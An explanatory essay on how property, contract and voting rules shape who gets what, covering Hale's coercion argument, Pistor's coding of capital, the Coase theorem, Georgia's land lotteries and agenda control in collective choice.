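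Two Supreme Court rulings on the minimum wage used different baselines for what counts as leaving things alone. In 1923 the Court struck down a minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C., partly because it forced an employer to support a poor person for whose poverty he was not responsible. In 1937 it upheld a similar law in Washington State, and Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the community did not have to subsidise employers who paid less than a living wage. Suppose the baker needs 45 to live, her wage is 40, and the town makes up the rest. The 1923 majority would have seen a law raising her wage to 45 as taking 5 from the owner and giving it to her, while the 1937 majority would have seen the lack of such a law as making taxpayers give 5 to the owner.

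Hale had made the same point about taxes. He imagined a streetcar conductor who hands one passenger $4.95 in change and another five cents. This looks like favouritism until we learn that the first paid with a five-dollar bill and the second with a dime. A tax that takes $9,990,000 from one person and nothing from another also looks monstrous, he wrote, if we forget that property law gave the first an income of ten million dollars. The comparison assumes that the whole income came from legal arrangements and that the rich man did nothing to deserve it. Hale acknowledged that some other reason might justify the gap.

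Bernstein challenged Sunstein's account as history. In Sunstein (2003), *Reply*, Sunstein conceded that his original article "was not a work of legal history" and called Bernstein's research extremely valuable, though he thought it left the Court's view of the state's regulatory power unclear. In a 1917 case that is awkward for Sunstein, the Court let New York replace the common law of workplace accidents with compulsory compensation and held that nobody has a vested right to keep a legal rule as it is. The justices evidently knew that legislatures could change the common law, which weakens Sunstein's claim about what they believed. But it does not support the argument that enforcing existing contracts is neutral and changing the rules is not. Sunstein's article matters mainly because people still make that argument.

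### Capital and the lawyers who code it

Hale's worker bargains with one employer about one wage, but Katharina Pistor studies how owners use private law to gain an advantage over people they never bargain with. Her book *The Code of Capital* (2019) argues that an asset becomes capital, meaning something that produces wealth for its holder, when lawyers "code" it using contract, property, collateral, trust, corporate and bankruptcy law. This gives the holder's claim up to four advantages. Priority ranks it ahead of other people's claims to the same asset, durability makes it last, and universality makes it hold against people in other places who never agreed to it. Convertibility lets the holder exchange it for state money on demand, which protects its value in a crisis.

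Suppose the bakery fails with 100 left in assets. It owes 100 to a bank and 100 to the millers who supplied flour on credit. If creditors rank equally, the bank and the millers get 50 each. If the bank took the ovens and the rest of the assets as collateral, it gets the full 100 and the millers get nothing. The millers did not sign the loan agreement, but the state enforces it against them. They could protect themselves by charging more or asking for collateral of their own. A large supplier with good lawyers probably would, so the rule is worth most to creditors who can afford to use it, even though it is open to everyone.

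Whether the collateral creates wealth here depends on what "creating wealth" means. *The Political Economy of Private Law*, a critical essay on Pistor's book, points out that she shifts between producing wealth and securing lasting ownership of it. When the bakery fails, the collateral moves 50 from the millers to the bank and produces nothing. But if the bank would not have lent without it, the bakery may have existed only because of the collateral. Another review, *Pistor's Code of Capital* (2021), accepts that she traces much inequality to overlooked legal rules, but finds her deeper explanation, that law is part of what capital is, unsuccessful. Neither criticism undermines the bankruptcy example, but both count against the bolder claims that capital owes its power to produce wealth to law.

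Pistor's evidence on intent differs from Slobodian's, because the lawyers she describes have no programme for the world economy. They work to help the clients who pay them, and the general pattern comes from thousands of such jobs. When the book came out, she said she did not want to "accuse or indict lawyers", according to Columbia Law School's *Katharina Pistor Cracks the Legal Code of Wealth and Inequality*. The book's description has capital created "behind closed doors in the offices of private attorneys", but this mostly reflects professional confidentiality and a subject few outsiders understand, rather than concealment. The millers may not know about the bank's claim, but in many countries they could look it up in a public register.

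Pistor's work and Hale's are both important to the law and political economy movement, a network of mainly American legal scholars that formed in the late 2010s. Its members object to treating markets as a sphere of efficiency that law merely supports, and leaving the tax system to correct inequality afterwards. They argue that if bankruptcy and employment rules already decide much of the distribution, citizens should debate those rules as openly as they debate taxes. The historian Samuel Moyn, in *Law as the Code of Inequality and Wealth*, praises Pistor for showing that legal scholars can add something essential to arguments about markets and injustice. Some conservative critics of capitalism, such as the journalist Sohrab Ahmari, now cite Hale too.

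### Is a refusal a threat?

Richard Epstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is a prominent defender of the rules that Hale attacked. His list, in a Federalist Society summary, consists of self-ownership, first possession, voluntary exchange and protection against aggression. He would let the state override these rules only in narrow circumstances and with compensation. *The Assault that Failed* (Epstein 1999) ranks Hale among the most formidable opponents of laissez-faire in the first half of the twentieth century.

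Epstein argues that refusing to deal with someone is not coercion, which he defines in Cato Unbound's *Justifying (Some) Coercion* (2007) as threatening force to achieve some conscious end. If turning down an offer counted as coercion, he argues, every negotiation would be suspect and no transaction would be voluntary. He allows that a monopolist's refusal is more serious, but says that most labour markets have many employers. By his definition, the minimum wage is coercive, since the state threatens the employer and so limits the worker's choices as well.

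If several bakeries compete for the baker, they will bid up her fallback until it is close to 60, the most that an owner with a fallback of 40 could pay. Nobody then has much power over her. Hale would have accepted this, since he wrote that an employer's threat is effective in proportion to how hard it is to find another job. But she still has to work for somebody, and the most that anyone will pay her still depends on how many people own ovens and how many have only their labour to sell.

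Hayek's definition lies between the two. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he wrote that one person coerces another by controlling the other's circumstances so that the other has to serve his purposes. A famous painter who refuses to work below a high price coerces no one, because people can live without his portraits. The owner of the only spring in an oasis can coerce settlers who came there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. Hayek accepted that an employer might have this kind of power in a mining town or when unemployment is high. Some libertarians think he conceded too much. An essay from the Mises Institute objects that he counted even a nagging spouse as coercive, and that the word loses its clear boundary once it covers more than physical violence.

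The philosopher Matt Zwolinski raises the best objection to Hale's own, much wider definition of coercion. His *Are Markets Coercive?* applies Hale's reasoning to the human body. The law lets people keep their kidneys, and the state will stop anyone who tries to take one. If state-backed exclusion is coercive, then someone who refuses to donate a kidney is coercing the patient who will die without it. Hale could accept this, because he didn't mean the word as a criticism. People who use his argument to condemn capitalism can't, because if keeping your own kidneys is coercive, then calling something coercive doesn't show that it is wrong. Zwolinski proposes to call all such exclusion coercive and then ask how much each case matters. On this approach, a town with one employer is troubling, but a competitive market with a decent safety net usually is not.

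The baker's wage does not depend on whether the owner's refusal is called coercion. Even if Epstein, Hayek or Zwolinski is right about the label, the baker will still earn 40 under one law of contract and 50 under another.

### Better for everyone, but by how much?

Epstein's stronger argument is that property and contract make people better off. He concedes that the state uses force to protect them, and he justifies the force by its results. Enforceable contracts let strangers trade over time, and farmers plant more when they can keep other people's cattle out. He says common land could rightly become private because this benefits everyone in the long run. If he is right, Hale's hungry worker is comparing his situation with the wrong alternative, because without property law he could take any food he found, but so could everyone else, and there would be much less of it.

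This is a good reason to have property law, but property law comes in many versions. Epstein's own example is the open range, where cattle may roam freely and landowners who want to keep them out must build fences. He thinks this rule can benefit every landowner where land is cheap, dry and fit only for grazing, and that it will give way once the land has several uses. But a wheat farmer will want the change sooner than a rancher, so for some years different rules will suit them. Both may be better off under either rule than with no rule, but that does not tell them which to choose. The same is true of rules on non-compete clauses and the priority of creditors.

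Epstein could use Robert Nozick's point that a rule is not partisan merely because some people gain more from it than others. This answers anyone who infers bias from unequal gains alone. But it does not support treating the common-law rules of property and contract as neutral and every change to them as interference, which is the view Hale and Sunstein attacked.

Barbara Fried, whose *The Progressive Assault on Laissez Faire* (1998) is the main study of Hale, admires his critique but stresses that it does not address whether the coercive force of property rights is desirable, a point on which many of his contemporaries misunderstood him. She thinks his purpose was probably largely tactical, since the courts were striking down redistributive laws in the name of freedom and he wanted to remove that obstacle. Ayres (1999) goes further in *Discrediting the Free Market*, a review of her book,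 and writes that Hale's circle demolished the standard defences of the free market long ago. That is true of the defence that markets are free of coercion by definition, but the defence that they work better than the alternatives is a factual claim, which no analysis of legal concepts could refute.

So a modest version of Hale's main conclusion holds. Every law of property and contract affects who gets what, and the common law has no special claim to neutrality. The accusation of bias contains three claims, and his argument proves only the first, that a rule has unequal effects. That argument holds even if every judge who shaped the common law was impartial and candid.

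It also leaves open which law is better, and much of Hale's essay is about how to decide. He asked whether a given income persuades anyone to do something useful. He thought that interest does to some extent, because it encourages saving, but that rent from city land does not. He also asked whether owners had paid full price for rights that a reform would take away, since that would give them some claim to sympathy. He noted that the law seldom compensates workers who lose a job or a skill they spent years acquiring, though their hardship may be as great. On several of these questions, he said that economists did not know enough to advise governments.

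## Do starting shares decide the outcome even when the rules are fair?

Hale asked how the law affects the wage of someone who owns nothing. We can also hold the law fixed and vary people's starting shares, meaning what they own when the law begins to apply. Suppose nobody cheats, everyone faces the same prices, and every trade is voluntary. Economists have long known what decides who ends up with more in such a market.

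### One market, many outcomes

In a simple example, trader A starts with 90 units of grain and 30 of cloth, and trader B starts with 10 of grain and 70 of cloth. Each trader's satisfaction is √(grain × cloth), so both prefer a balanced mixture to a lot of one good. Before trading, A's satisfaction is about 52 and B's is about 26.

At a price of one grain for one cloth, traders with these tastes want equal amounts of each good. A therefore sells 30 grain for 30 cloth, which is the trade B wants to make. At any other price, one of the goods would be left over. A ends up with 60 of each good and B with 40 of each, so A's satisfaction rises to 60 and B's to 40. Economists call this outcome efficient because no further trade could help one without hurting the other.

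But 50 of each good for both traders would also be efficient, as would any other split that gives each of them as much grain as cloth. The market arrives at 60–40 because A's goods were worth 120 at the market price and B's were worth 80. If A had given B 20 grain before the market opened, the same rules would have led to 50–50. If the two traders haggle over a single deal instead of trading at a market price, their starting shares limit A to somewhere between 52 and 74 of each good, because one of them would refuse anything outside that range. Splitting the gain equally, as in the baker's case, would give A about 63.

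The general result is the second welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1950s. Under certain conditions, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome, provided that the government first rearranges the starting shares. The conditions are demanding:

- No trader is large enough to influence prices.
- There is a market for everything people care about, including clean air and goods delivered in the future.
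- Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.
- People prefer mixtures to extremes, and producing on a larger scale does not keep making goods cheaper.
- The transfers depend on nothing that people can change. If the government takes grain from whoever grew the most, people will grow less.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because people can change their income, their savings, and almost anything else that shows who can give something up without hardship.

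Defenders of markets have used the theorem to argue that governments should leave prices alone and deal with inequality through transfers. Their critics can use it equally well, because if the same rules can produce 60–40, 50–50 or 10–90, nobody can show that 60–40 is fair by pointing to the rules alone. Somebody has to defend the starting shares separately or replace them, for instance by giving everyone an equal budget to bid with.

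### Who pays for the noise

The traders owned goods, but people also start with legal rights, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Ronald Coase discussed such rights in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), using the case of a London confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Suppose running the machines is worth 300 a year to the confectioner and the noise costs the doctor 200. If the law protects the doctor, the confectioner can pay him between 200 and 300 to put up with the noise. If the law protects the confectioner, the doctor would offer at most 200 to stop it, and the confectioner would refuse. The machines run whichever side the law protects, though they would stop in both cases if the noise cost the doctor 400.

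As with the baker's labour, free bargaining leads to the most valuable use whoever holds the right, a result known as the Coase theorem. The machines run either way, but the right still decides who pays. If the doctor holds the right and the neighbours settle on 250, the doctor ends the year 50 better off, rather than 200 worse off without it.

The history of land in Palm Springs, California, fits the theorem well. The federal government had assigned alternate blocks there to the Agua Caliente tribe and to a non-Indian landowner. Legal limits on selling, mortgaging and leasing the tribal blocks kept them mostly empty while houses went up on the others. Congress loosened the limits in 1959, which led the number of homes and the value of real estate on the two sets of blocks to converge, according to Turtle Talk's *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase* (2009), which reproduces the abstract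 of Akee's study. But this did not ensure that the tribe's members got the money. In 1968 a California newspaper, the Press-Enterprise, won a Pulitzer Prize for exposing corruption in the courts' handling of their property.

Coase stressed that bargaining is usually not free, and that the initial assignment of rights therefore affects how people use resources as well as who gets paid. A factory cannot easily negotiate with ten thousand neighbours, any of whom may hold out for more. Even two people can fail to agree. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that if a buyer and seller don't know what an item is worth to each other, and either might value it more, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Each side gains by misstating its value, and this sometimes prevents a trade that would have benefited both.

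Wealth can affect the outcome even when bargaining is free. Suppose a poor family would want 5,000 a year to put up with fumes but could pay no more than 500 to stop them, and a factory would gain 2,000 a year by emitting them. If the family holds the right, the air stays clean. If the factory holds it, the family cannot pay enough to stop the fumes, and the air is dirty. Both outcomes are efficient, and the starting shares decide which one occurs.

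People may also value a thing more because they own it. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler tested this in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). They gave coffee mugs, which the campus shop sold for about $6, to half of a class of 44 Cornell students and let them trade with the other half. The mugs were assigned at random, so about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands. In each of four rounds, between one and four did. The median owner wanted at least $5.25 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay at most about $2.25 to $2.75. The same students traded tokens with a fixed cash value as theory predicts, so they understood how the market worked.

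In a later version, sellers wanted a median of $7.12 for their mugs and buyers offered $2.87. A third group, who chose between a mug and cash, valued the mug at $3.12. Sellers and choosers could both leave with either a mug or money, so differences in wealth cannot explain the gap between them.

Later work makes the effect look less general. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) found no gap for mugs after giving people training, paid practice and anonymity, and John List found little sign of the effect among experienced traders of sports memorabilia. The effect probably matters more for a family asked to sell its right to quiet than for companies that trade licences every week. Practice doesn't remove the problems of wealth and private information.

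### What cheaper bargaining leaves undecided

If the cost of bargaining is the main obstacle, then cheaper bargaining should make many rules unnecessary. Seb Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, applies this argument to AI in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows its owner's preferences and can strike thousands of small deals a day. For example, if a child with asthma lives on your street, the street's agents ask a high price for any diesel truck to pass through, and the truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents drop the price to zero.

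Others expect this too. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, writes that AI is already "collapsing" these costs. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter from the National Bureau of Economic Research, also predicts dramatic reductions, but says results will depend on whether agents work inside one company's platform or across several. Practical trials are still small. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes one in which agents introduce people at an event to each other, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions.

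Krier recognizes that somebody must still decide whether the truck has a right to pass or the residents have a right to clean air, and he calls this "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". Suppose 1,000 trucks a year would each save 5 by using the street and cost the residents 3. If the residents hold the right and bargaining is impossible, the trucks stay out, and the drivers lose 5,000 to spare the residents 3,000 in harm. Agents would prevent this net loss of 2,000 by negotiating a price for passage. At 4 per truck, halfway between 3 and 5, the drivers would pay the residents 4,000 a year. If the drivers held the right, they would pay nothing and the residents would bear the harm. So even when bargaining costs nothing, who holds the right makes a difference of 4,000 a year to each side. Without bargaining, the difference is 3,000 for the residents and 5,000 for the drivers.

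Krier's own answer is that centuries of court decisions have already settled many of these rights, and that we should start from them and leave any changes to democratic politics. He considers democratic institutions slow and captured, and hopes that agents will improve them. His view is more candid than the one Sunstein attributed to the *Lochner* justices, since Krier treats existing law as a choice that voters may revise. But it starts with a presumption in favor of current rights holders, and it offers little guidance where courts have never settled who owns something.

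Krier also proposes that money settle commercial matters, such as delivery routes, and that equal votes settle community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood. Yet in his example of an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood, the developer buys the consent of every homeowner, so money settles the matter. Tenants have no right of consent to sell, though he would let other residents bargain with owners who hold out. Whether an issue goes to a vote or to a market will often decide the outcome, and agents cannot choose between the two on anyone's behalf without first knowing whose instructions count.

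His remedies for dishonest bargaining meet the same difficulty. To stop homeowners from naming absurd prices, he suggests taxing them on the price they claim. At 1 per cent, a family that truly would not leave its home for less than a million would owe 10,000 a year. A rich family could pay this, but a poor one might have to lower its claim, so the claims would reflect what people can afford as well as what they value. Krier would give everyone a basic allowance of computing power to run an agent, which would help. A reader commenting on the essay at Cosmos Institute objects that the system could still work best for the rich, who would have better agents. If agents differ much in skill, the quality of a person's agent becomes part of their starting share.

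### Do starting shares fade?

Unequal starting shares would worry people less if they wore off. A simple model shows when they do. Let x be what somebody holds, and suppose it grows at the rate

**dx/dt = r·x^a**

where r sets the general pace and a determines how growth depends on size. If a is 1, doubling your holdings doubles your growth, so everyone grows by the same percentage and the ratio between them never changes. If a is below 1, larger holders grow by a smaller percentage, and the ratio shrinks towards 1. If a is above 1, they grow by a larger percentage, and it widens.

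Start with the traders' 60 and 40, a ratio of 1.5 to 1, and let 20 periods pass:

| a | r | Larger holder | Smaller holder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 315 | 266 | about 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 163 | 109 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,181 | 296 | about 4 to 1 |

The smaller holder follows the larger one's path after a fixed delay for as long as both keep growing. When a is 1.5, the delay is about 6 periods, the time she takes to get from 40 to 60. The gap between them is 20 units at the start and almost 900 after 20 periods. The larger holder's wealth would become infinite after about 26 periods, which cannot happen, so an exponent above 1 can only describe a phase that ends when something runs out. A rival who is eliminated or shut out during that phase doesn't benefit when it ends. Even when a is 0.5, the gap grows from 20 to 48 units, although the ratio of the larger holding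 to the smaller one falls.

Nobody has measured the exponent a for AI capital, meaning the chips, data centres and trained models that a company owns. Some evidence suggests diminishing returns. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that ten times as much computing reduced their models' prediction error by only about 11 per cent. But customers pay for finished work, and a small drop in error may let a model finish a job it used to fail. A company can also sell one trained model to millions of customers and use it to help build the next one, both of which would raise a. Forecasters who expect AI to automate its own development are in effect predicting that a will exceed 1 for a time. On the other hand, chips lose value within a few years and competitors copy methods. AI companies' recent growth doesn't settle what a is, because much of the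 money came from outside investors and not from what the companies already owned.

### What Georgia's lotteries left behind

There is better evidence on land and family wealth. In the first third of the nineteenth century, the state of Georgia gave away more than two-thirds of its territory by lottery. Land companies had bribed most of the legislature in the 1790s, and later politicians wanted a method that nobody could rig. Officials drew names from one barrel and parcels or blank slips from another. Winners could sell their land at once without visiting it. Because chance decided the starting shares, researchers can compare people and places that differed in little else.

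Bleakley and Ferrie (2012) studied parcel sizes in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, a draft they mark as preliminary. Surveyors had cut each newly opened area into equal squares, from 40 acres where people expected gold to 490 acres around the southeastern swamps. If Coase's theorem held in the short run, farmers would soon have bought and sold land until their farms were the right size for the soil. Bleakley and Ferrie tested this by comparing Georgia's lottery counties with counties up to 200 kilometres away, where settlers had acquired land piece by piece. They assigned each outside county the parcel size of the nearest lottery land, to filter out the effect of the soil.

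Until about 1880, each extra acre in the originally assigned parcel was associated with an extra acre in the average farm. The effect had fallen by about half by 1900 and disappeared by the middle of the twentieth century, roughly 150 years after the first lotteries. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that wrongly sized farms lowered land values by about 20 per cent in the late nineteenth century.

In their explanation, the farmers act rationally. Suppose two neighbours each have 10 acres too few, and each one's loss equals the square of the shortfall. If one buys 10 acres from the other, his loss falls from 100 to zero, but hers rises from 100 to 400 because she is now 20 acres short. He gains less than she loses, so he can't pay her enough to make the sale worthwhile. A farmer could buy a whole neighbouring farm instead, but its single owner could hold out for most of the gain. Every plot in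 Georgia had an owner from the first day, whereas in Alabama and Florida, where surveyors also drew grids, much of the land stayed unclaimed for decades and a settler could add an empty plot next door.

Concentrated ownership can have similar lasting effects. In *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States*, Smith (2024) uses the checkerboard formula that assigned land to different owners. He finds that areas where a few people once held much of the land now have 4.5 per cent lower land values and 23 per cent less fixed capital, such as buildings. The effects are 23 to 64 per cent as large as they were 150 years ago. He attributes them to contracts that paid landlords a share of the crop, which gave neither landlord nor tenant much reason to invest.

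Differences in family wealth were less lasting. In the Cherokee Land Lottery of 1832, nearly every adult white man in Georgia entered for one of 18,309 parcels of 160 acres. For *Shocking Behavior* (2010), Bleakley and Ferrie traced 14,306 eligible men in the 1850 census and matched them with the published list of winners. The winners were about $750 richer in 1850, roughly five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. They had slightly more children than the losers, but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons were not detectably richer in 1860 or 1870, and their grandchildren were no more literate.

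In the same sample, a father with 10 per cent more wealth typically had a son with 1.3 to 2.8 per cent more. Wealth won by chance had no clear effect of this kind, which led Bleakley and Ferrie to conclude that families pass on something other than money, such as skills or attitudes. But the sons may still have inherited a share of the prize. If the winners had simply divided their gain among their children, each would have received about $140, and Bleakley and Ferrie cannot firmly rule that out. They can rule out a windfall that had been growing at much more than 3 per cent a year since 1850.

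The Georgia land lottery did not help everyone who won. Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Up from Poverty?*, found that the poorest third of winners were as poor after 18 years as the poorest third of losers, and the gains went mostly to people in the upper half. This fits Weiman's (1991) findings on the resale market on the Georgia frontier, in *Peopling the Land by Lottery?*. Large slaveholders bought up the best cotton land, often before they moved there, and pushed small farmers onto poorer soil. The lottery spread the land widely but left other wealth unchanged, so richer buyers could outbid the rest. Privatisation vouchers later raised the same problem.

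Settlers claimed land in Oklahoma from 1889 without knowing whether there was oil under it, and some later received oil royalties, typically an eighth of the value of production. *The Long-Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (Ellsworth, Fillmore and colleagues, 2023) used the 1940 census to compare these families' children with their neighbours' children. The oil families' children were 2 percentage points more likely to own a home (52 per cent of the neighbours' children owned one) and 2 points more likely to have income other than wages. They earned no higher wages and had no more schooling. These preliminary figures probably understate the effect of the oil, because they include families who had moved away before anyone found it.

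Among families, then, the advantage from a windfall seems to fade, as it would with an exponent below 1, largely because people spend money, divide it among their heirs, and die. Companies don't do these things on the same schedule, so family histories are a poor guide to how long a company's early lead would last.

The Georgia evidence on parcels supports only one of the three claims in the accusation of bias, that the rules had unequal effects. The surveyors used one parcel size for each area because it was simple, and nobody intended the farms to be the wrong size in 1880. The more important starting shares were set deliberately and publicly. Georgia's government expelled the Cherokee to obtain the land, and the rules kept Native Americans, enslaved people and free people of colour out of the draw. The winners and losers in these studies were all white men who had been allowed to enter.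 The fact that the winners' windfalls faded is no reason to think that the losses of Cherokee families faded too.

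## When several rules would suit everyone, who decides which is adopted?

Georgia's politicians settled on a lottery because earlier land sales had been corrupt. A group choosing a ground rule often has several options that would each leave every member better off than having no rule, but the members rank them differently. If they vote, the result can depend on who arranges the votes.

### Three villages and a lake

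Suppose three villages, Hill, Marsh and Ferry, fish the same lake and will soon empty it unless they limit the catch. They could auction fishing permits, give each village the same number, or hand them out in proportion to past catches. Hill has money but few boats, Marsh is poor, and Ferry has always caught the most.

| Village | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Auction | Equal permits | Past catches |
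| Marsh | Equal permits | Past catches | Auction |
| Ferry | Past catches | Auction | Equal permits |

Every village prefers any of these rules to an empty lake. But the majority's preferences among the rules are circular, since by two votes to one the villages prefer an auction to equal permits, equal permits to a rule based on past catches, and that rule to an auction.

Now suppose the chair puts two of the rules to a vote, then holds a second vote between the winner and the third. If the first vote is between the auction and equal permits, the auction wins and then loses to past catches. Whichever rule the chair holds back will win, so a chair from Ferry can get past catches and a chair from Hill can get an auction.

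The villages can try to outwit the chair. Hill likes past catches least and can see that they would beat an auction in the final vote, so it joins Marsh in voting for equal permits in the first round. Equal permits then beat past catches. But a chair who expects this can change the order of votes. If Ferry's chair saves the auction for the final vote instead, villages that think ahead will choose past catches. Each of the three rules still wins under one order of votes.

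In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) proved that such circles are normal when proposals can differ in more than one respect. A series of majority votes can lead from almost any outcome to almost any other. The proof assumes only that preferences have no sudden jumps and that no two people's preferences match exactly, even over a small range of options. According to McKelvey, whoever controls the agenda can even reach outcomes that everybody likes less than some alternative.

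For example, suppose each village may catch 30 tonnes a year. The chair proposes 0 for Hill and 35 each for Marsh and Ferry, and those two vote in favour. The next proposal is 10 for Hill, 0 for Marsh and 40 for Ferry, which Hill and Ferry support. The last is 20 for Hill, 10 for Marsh and 0 for Ferry, which Hill and Marsh support. Each change wins by two votes to one, but all three villages end up with a limit below the 30 tonnes they started with.

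Real committees rarely end up like this, because members notice where the votes are leading. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, also found that it is much easier to move a vote towards the middle of the members' views than away from it. If the proposals differ in only one respect, such as the length of the fishing season, the circles usually disappear and the middle view wins. These limits would probably keep the villages from ending up with the last set of quotas, but they don't help with the choice between an auction, equal permits and past catches.

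### Do the rules themselves hold still?

One remedy is to restrict what people may propose. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that a legislature's procedures can produce a stable result where unrestricted majority voting would not. He called such a result a structure-induced equilibrium.

Suppose the villages must vote separately on the length of the season and the mesh size of the nets. Hill wants 100 days and a 4-centimetre mesh, Marsh wants 150 days and 8 centimetres, and Ferry wants 200 days and 6 centimetres. The middle position wins each vote, so they settle on 150 days and 6 centimetres. If 50 days matter as much to each village as 2 centimetres of mesh, Marsh and Ferry would both prefer 160 days and 6.4 centimetres. The ban on packages protects Hill by preventing them from proposing that combination, which would leave Hill worse off.

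Marsh and Ferry have both a reason to abolish the ban and the votes to do it. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, called institutions "congealed tastes" because people who can predict what a rule will produce choose rules according to the outcomes they prefer. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Egypt and Social Choice* (2011), he wrote that rules are "just more alternatives in the policy space", and that people who keep losing under one set of rules will try, often successfully, to replace it. He thought the main difference was that people take longer to become dissatisfied with a rule than with a single decision.

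Many rules last for generations, though if Riker were wholly right they would be as unstable as the votes they govern. Groups often require more than a simple majority to change their rules. Anyone who tries to change them and fails may suffer for it, so people try less often. The old rule also usually stays in force if a proposal fails, so a new rule must beat the old one as well as rival proposals.

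These obstacles slow change but don't prevent it. The US Senate requires two-thirds of those voting to end debate on a change to its rules. *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle 2016), first presented in 2010, describes how a simple majority could evade this requirement. The majority leader claims that each new Senate may adopt its rules afresh, the minority leader objects that the old rules carry over, and a majority votes to set the objection aside. In 2013 a majority did something similar when it overruled the presiding officer and let a simple majority end debate on most nominations, although the rules required three-fifths. Earlier majorities could have done this too, but many senators held back because they expected to be in the minority one day. As Shepsle puts it, a self-governing group cannot commit itself to keeping its rules.

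### The side that can afford to wait

Many rules arise without a vote, as people adjust to one another in what Hayek called spontaneous order. Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, explains the political scientist Jack Knight's argument about when such rules will be good for everyone. If nobody minds which rule is adopted, as with driving on the left or the right, people will settle on one easily. If they do mind, the result depends on what each side would be left with if they failed to agree.

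Suppose two countries, North and South, want to join their railways and need a common gauge. Each gains 60 if both use its own gauge and 40 if both use the other's, because it must then rebuild its track. North has a large home market and would still gain 30 if the railways stayed separate, while South would gain only 10. If North insists on its own gauge and the chance that talks fail is p, it can expect 60(1 − p) + 30p. This is more than the 40 it would get by giving way if p is below two-thirds. If South insists, it can expect 60(1 − p) + 10p, which is more than 40 only if p is below two-fifths, so South will give way first.

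A fallback affects the choice of a rule much as it affected the baker's wage, but a rule can last for decades and bind people who took no part in the bargain. Knight used this argument to explain why so many societies developed customs that kept women from owning property or taking part in public life. A woman who refused to go along usually had far more to lose than the man she was dealing with. After many such encounters, people came to expect that women would give way, and the expectation became a rule that favoured men without anyone having to design it that way.

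One reader of Farrell's post objected that this account starts from unequal power and so can't explain where the inequality came from. That is a fair criticism of the account as a history of relations between men and women, but it matters less for predicting which rule people will adopt, because the parties to a negotiation already have their fallbacks when it begins.

### Krasner's four cases

The political scientist Stephen Krasner applied a similar argument to governments. Economists who study international agreements often ask how governments can reach the Pareto frontier (the set of all efficient arrangements), for instance by sharing information and checking on each other. Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) that in communications, governments mostly disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose, and that the more powerful states usually decided.

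Krasner's clearest examples of power without agreement are radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites). Western governments wanted to broadcast across borders, and the Soviet bloc wanted to keep foreign stations out. The United States wanted to photograph any country and distribute the pictures, while many of the countries photographed wanted a right to refuse. A country with a transmitter or a satellite didn't need anyone's permission to use it, so governments established no common regime. Krasner writes that the stronger states have "simply done what they pleased".

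In *Diverging Orbits*, Peterson (2004) studied negotiations about satellite television and remote sensing and found that interests alone do not explain the results. The two sets of talks took place at roughly the same time but ended differently, which Peterson attributes partly to how governments understood each situation. Krasner's theory probably explains who could ignore an agreement better than it explains what each government wanted from one.

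Radio frequencies were different because any country, rich or poor, could ruin another's signal by transmitting on the same frequency, so everyone needed an agreement. Until the 1970s governments treated allocation mainly as a problem of avoiding interference, and there was little conflict. Then new technology made the spectrum more valuable, and developing countries objected to a system in which early users had taken the best frequencies. They had votes in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which allocates frequencies, and they won some changes. The dispute extended to orbital slots.

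International telephone service followed a similar course. For decades, national monopolies connected their networks and shared the revenue, which suited nearly all of them. In the 1980s, new technology and the opening of the American market to competition gave the United States and a few other countries a reason to want different rules and enough customers to have leverage in pressing for them. Krasner concluded that governments needed institutions to coordinate, but that the distribution of power explained which institutions they got.

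This conclusion could become circular, because it is easy to call the winner the more powerful party. We can avoid this only by identifying power in advance, for example by asking who owned the satellites or who could tolerate interference. We can do that for remote sensing and broadcasting. It is harder for the frequency dispute, because developing countries' influence came partly from the ITU's rule of one country, one vote, which governments had adopted earlier. An existing institution can therefore be a source of power as well as a result of it.

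### A date in the nuclear treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in July 1968. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covered the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five may keep their weapons for the time being but must not help other countries acquire any. All other members accept inspections and promise never to acquire nuclear weapons.

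The Non-Proliferation Treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state names no country and applies the same test to each. But the cutoff date, 1 January 1967, had passed eighteen months before any government could sign, so no country could still qualify. There was a good reason to choose a past date, because a future deadline would have encouraged governments to test a weapon while they could. Any date between October 1964, when China first tested a weapon, and May 1974, when India exploded its first device, would have produced the same list of five. A date at the start of 1960 would have excluded France and China.

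Governments without nuclear weapons had reasons to accept the treaty even on these terms. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons in the 1970s. A country that gave up the option was safer if its neighbours did too. But governments could have agreed on other rules, such as a ban for everyone or a freeze on the existing arsenals. India wanted the five nuclear powers to accept obligations of their own, and refused to sign.

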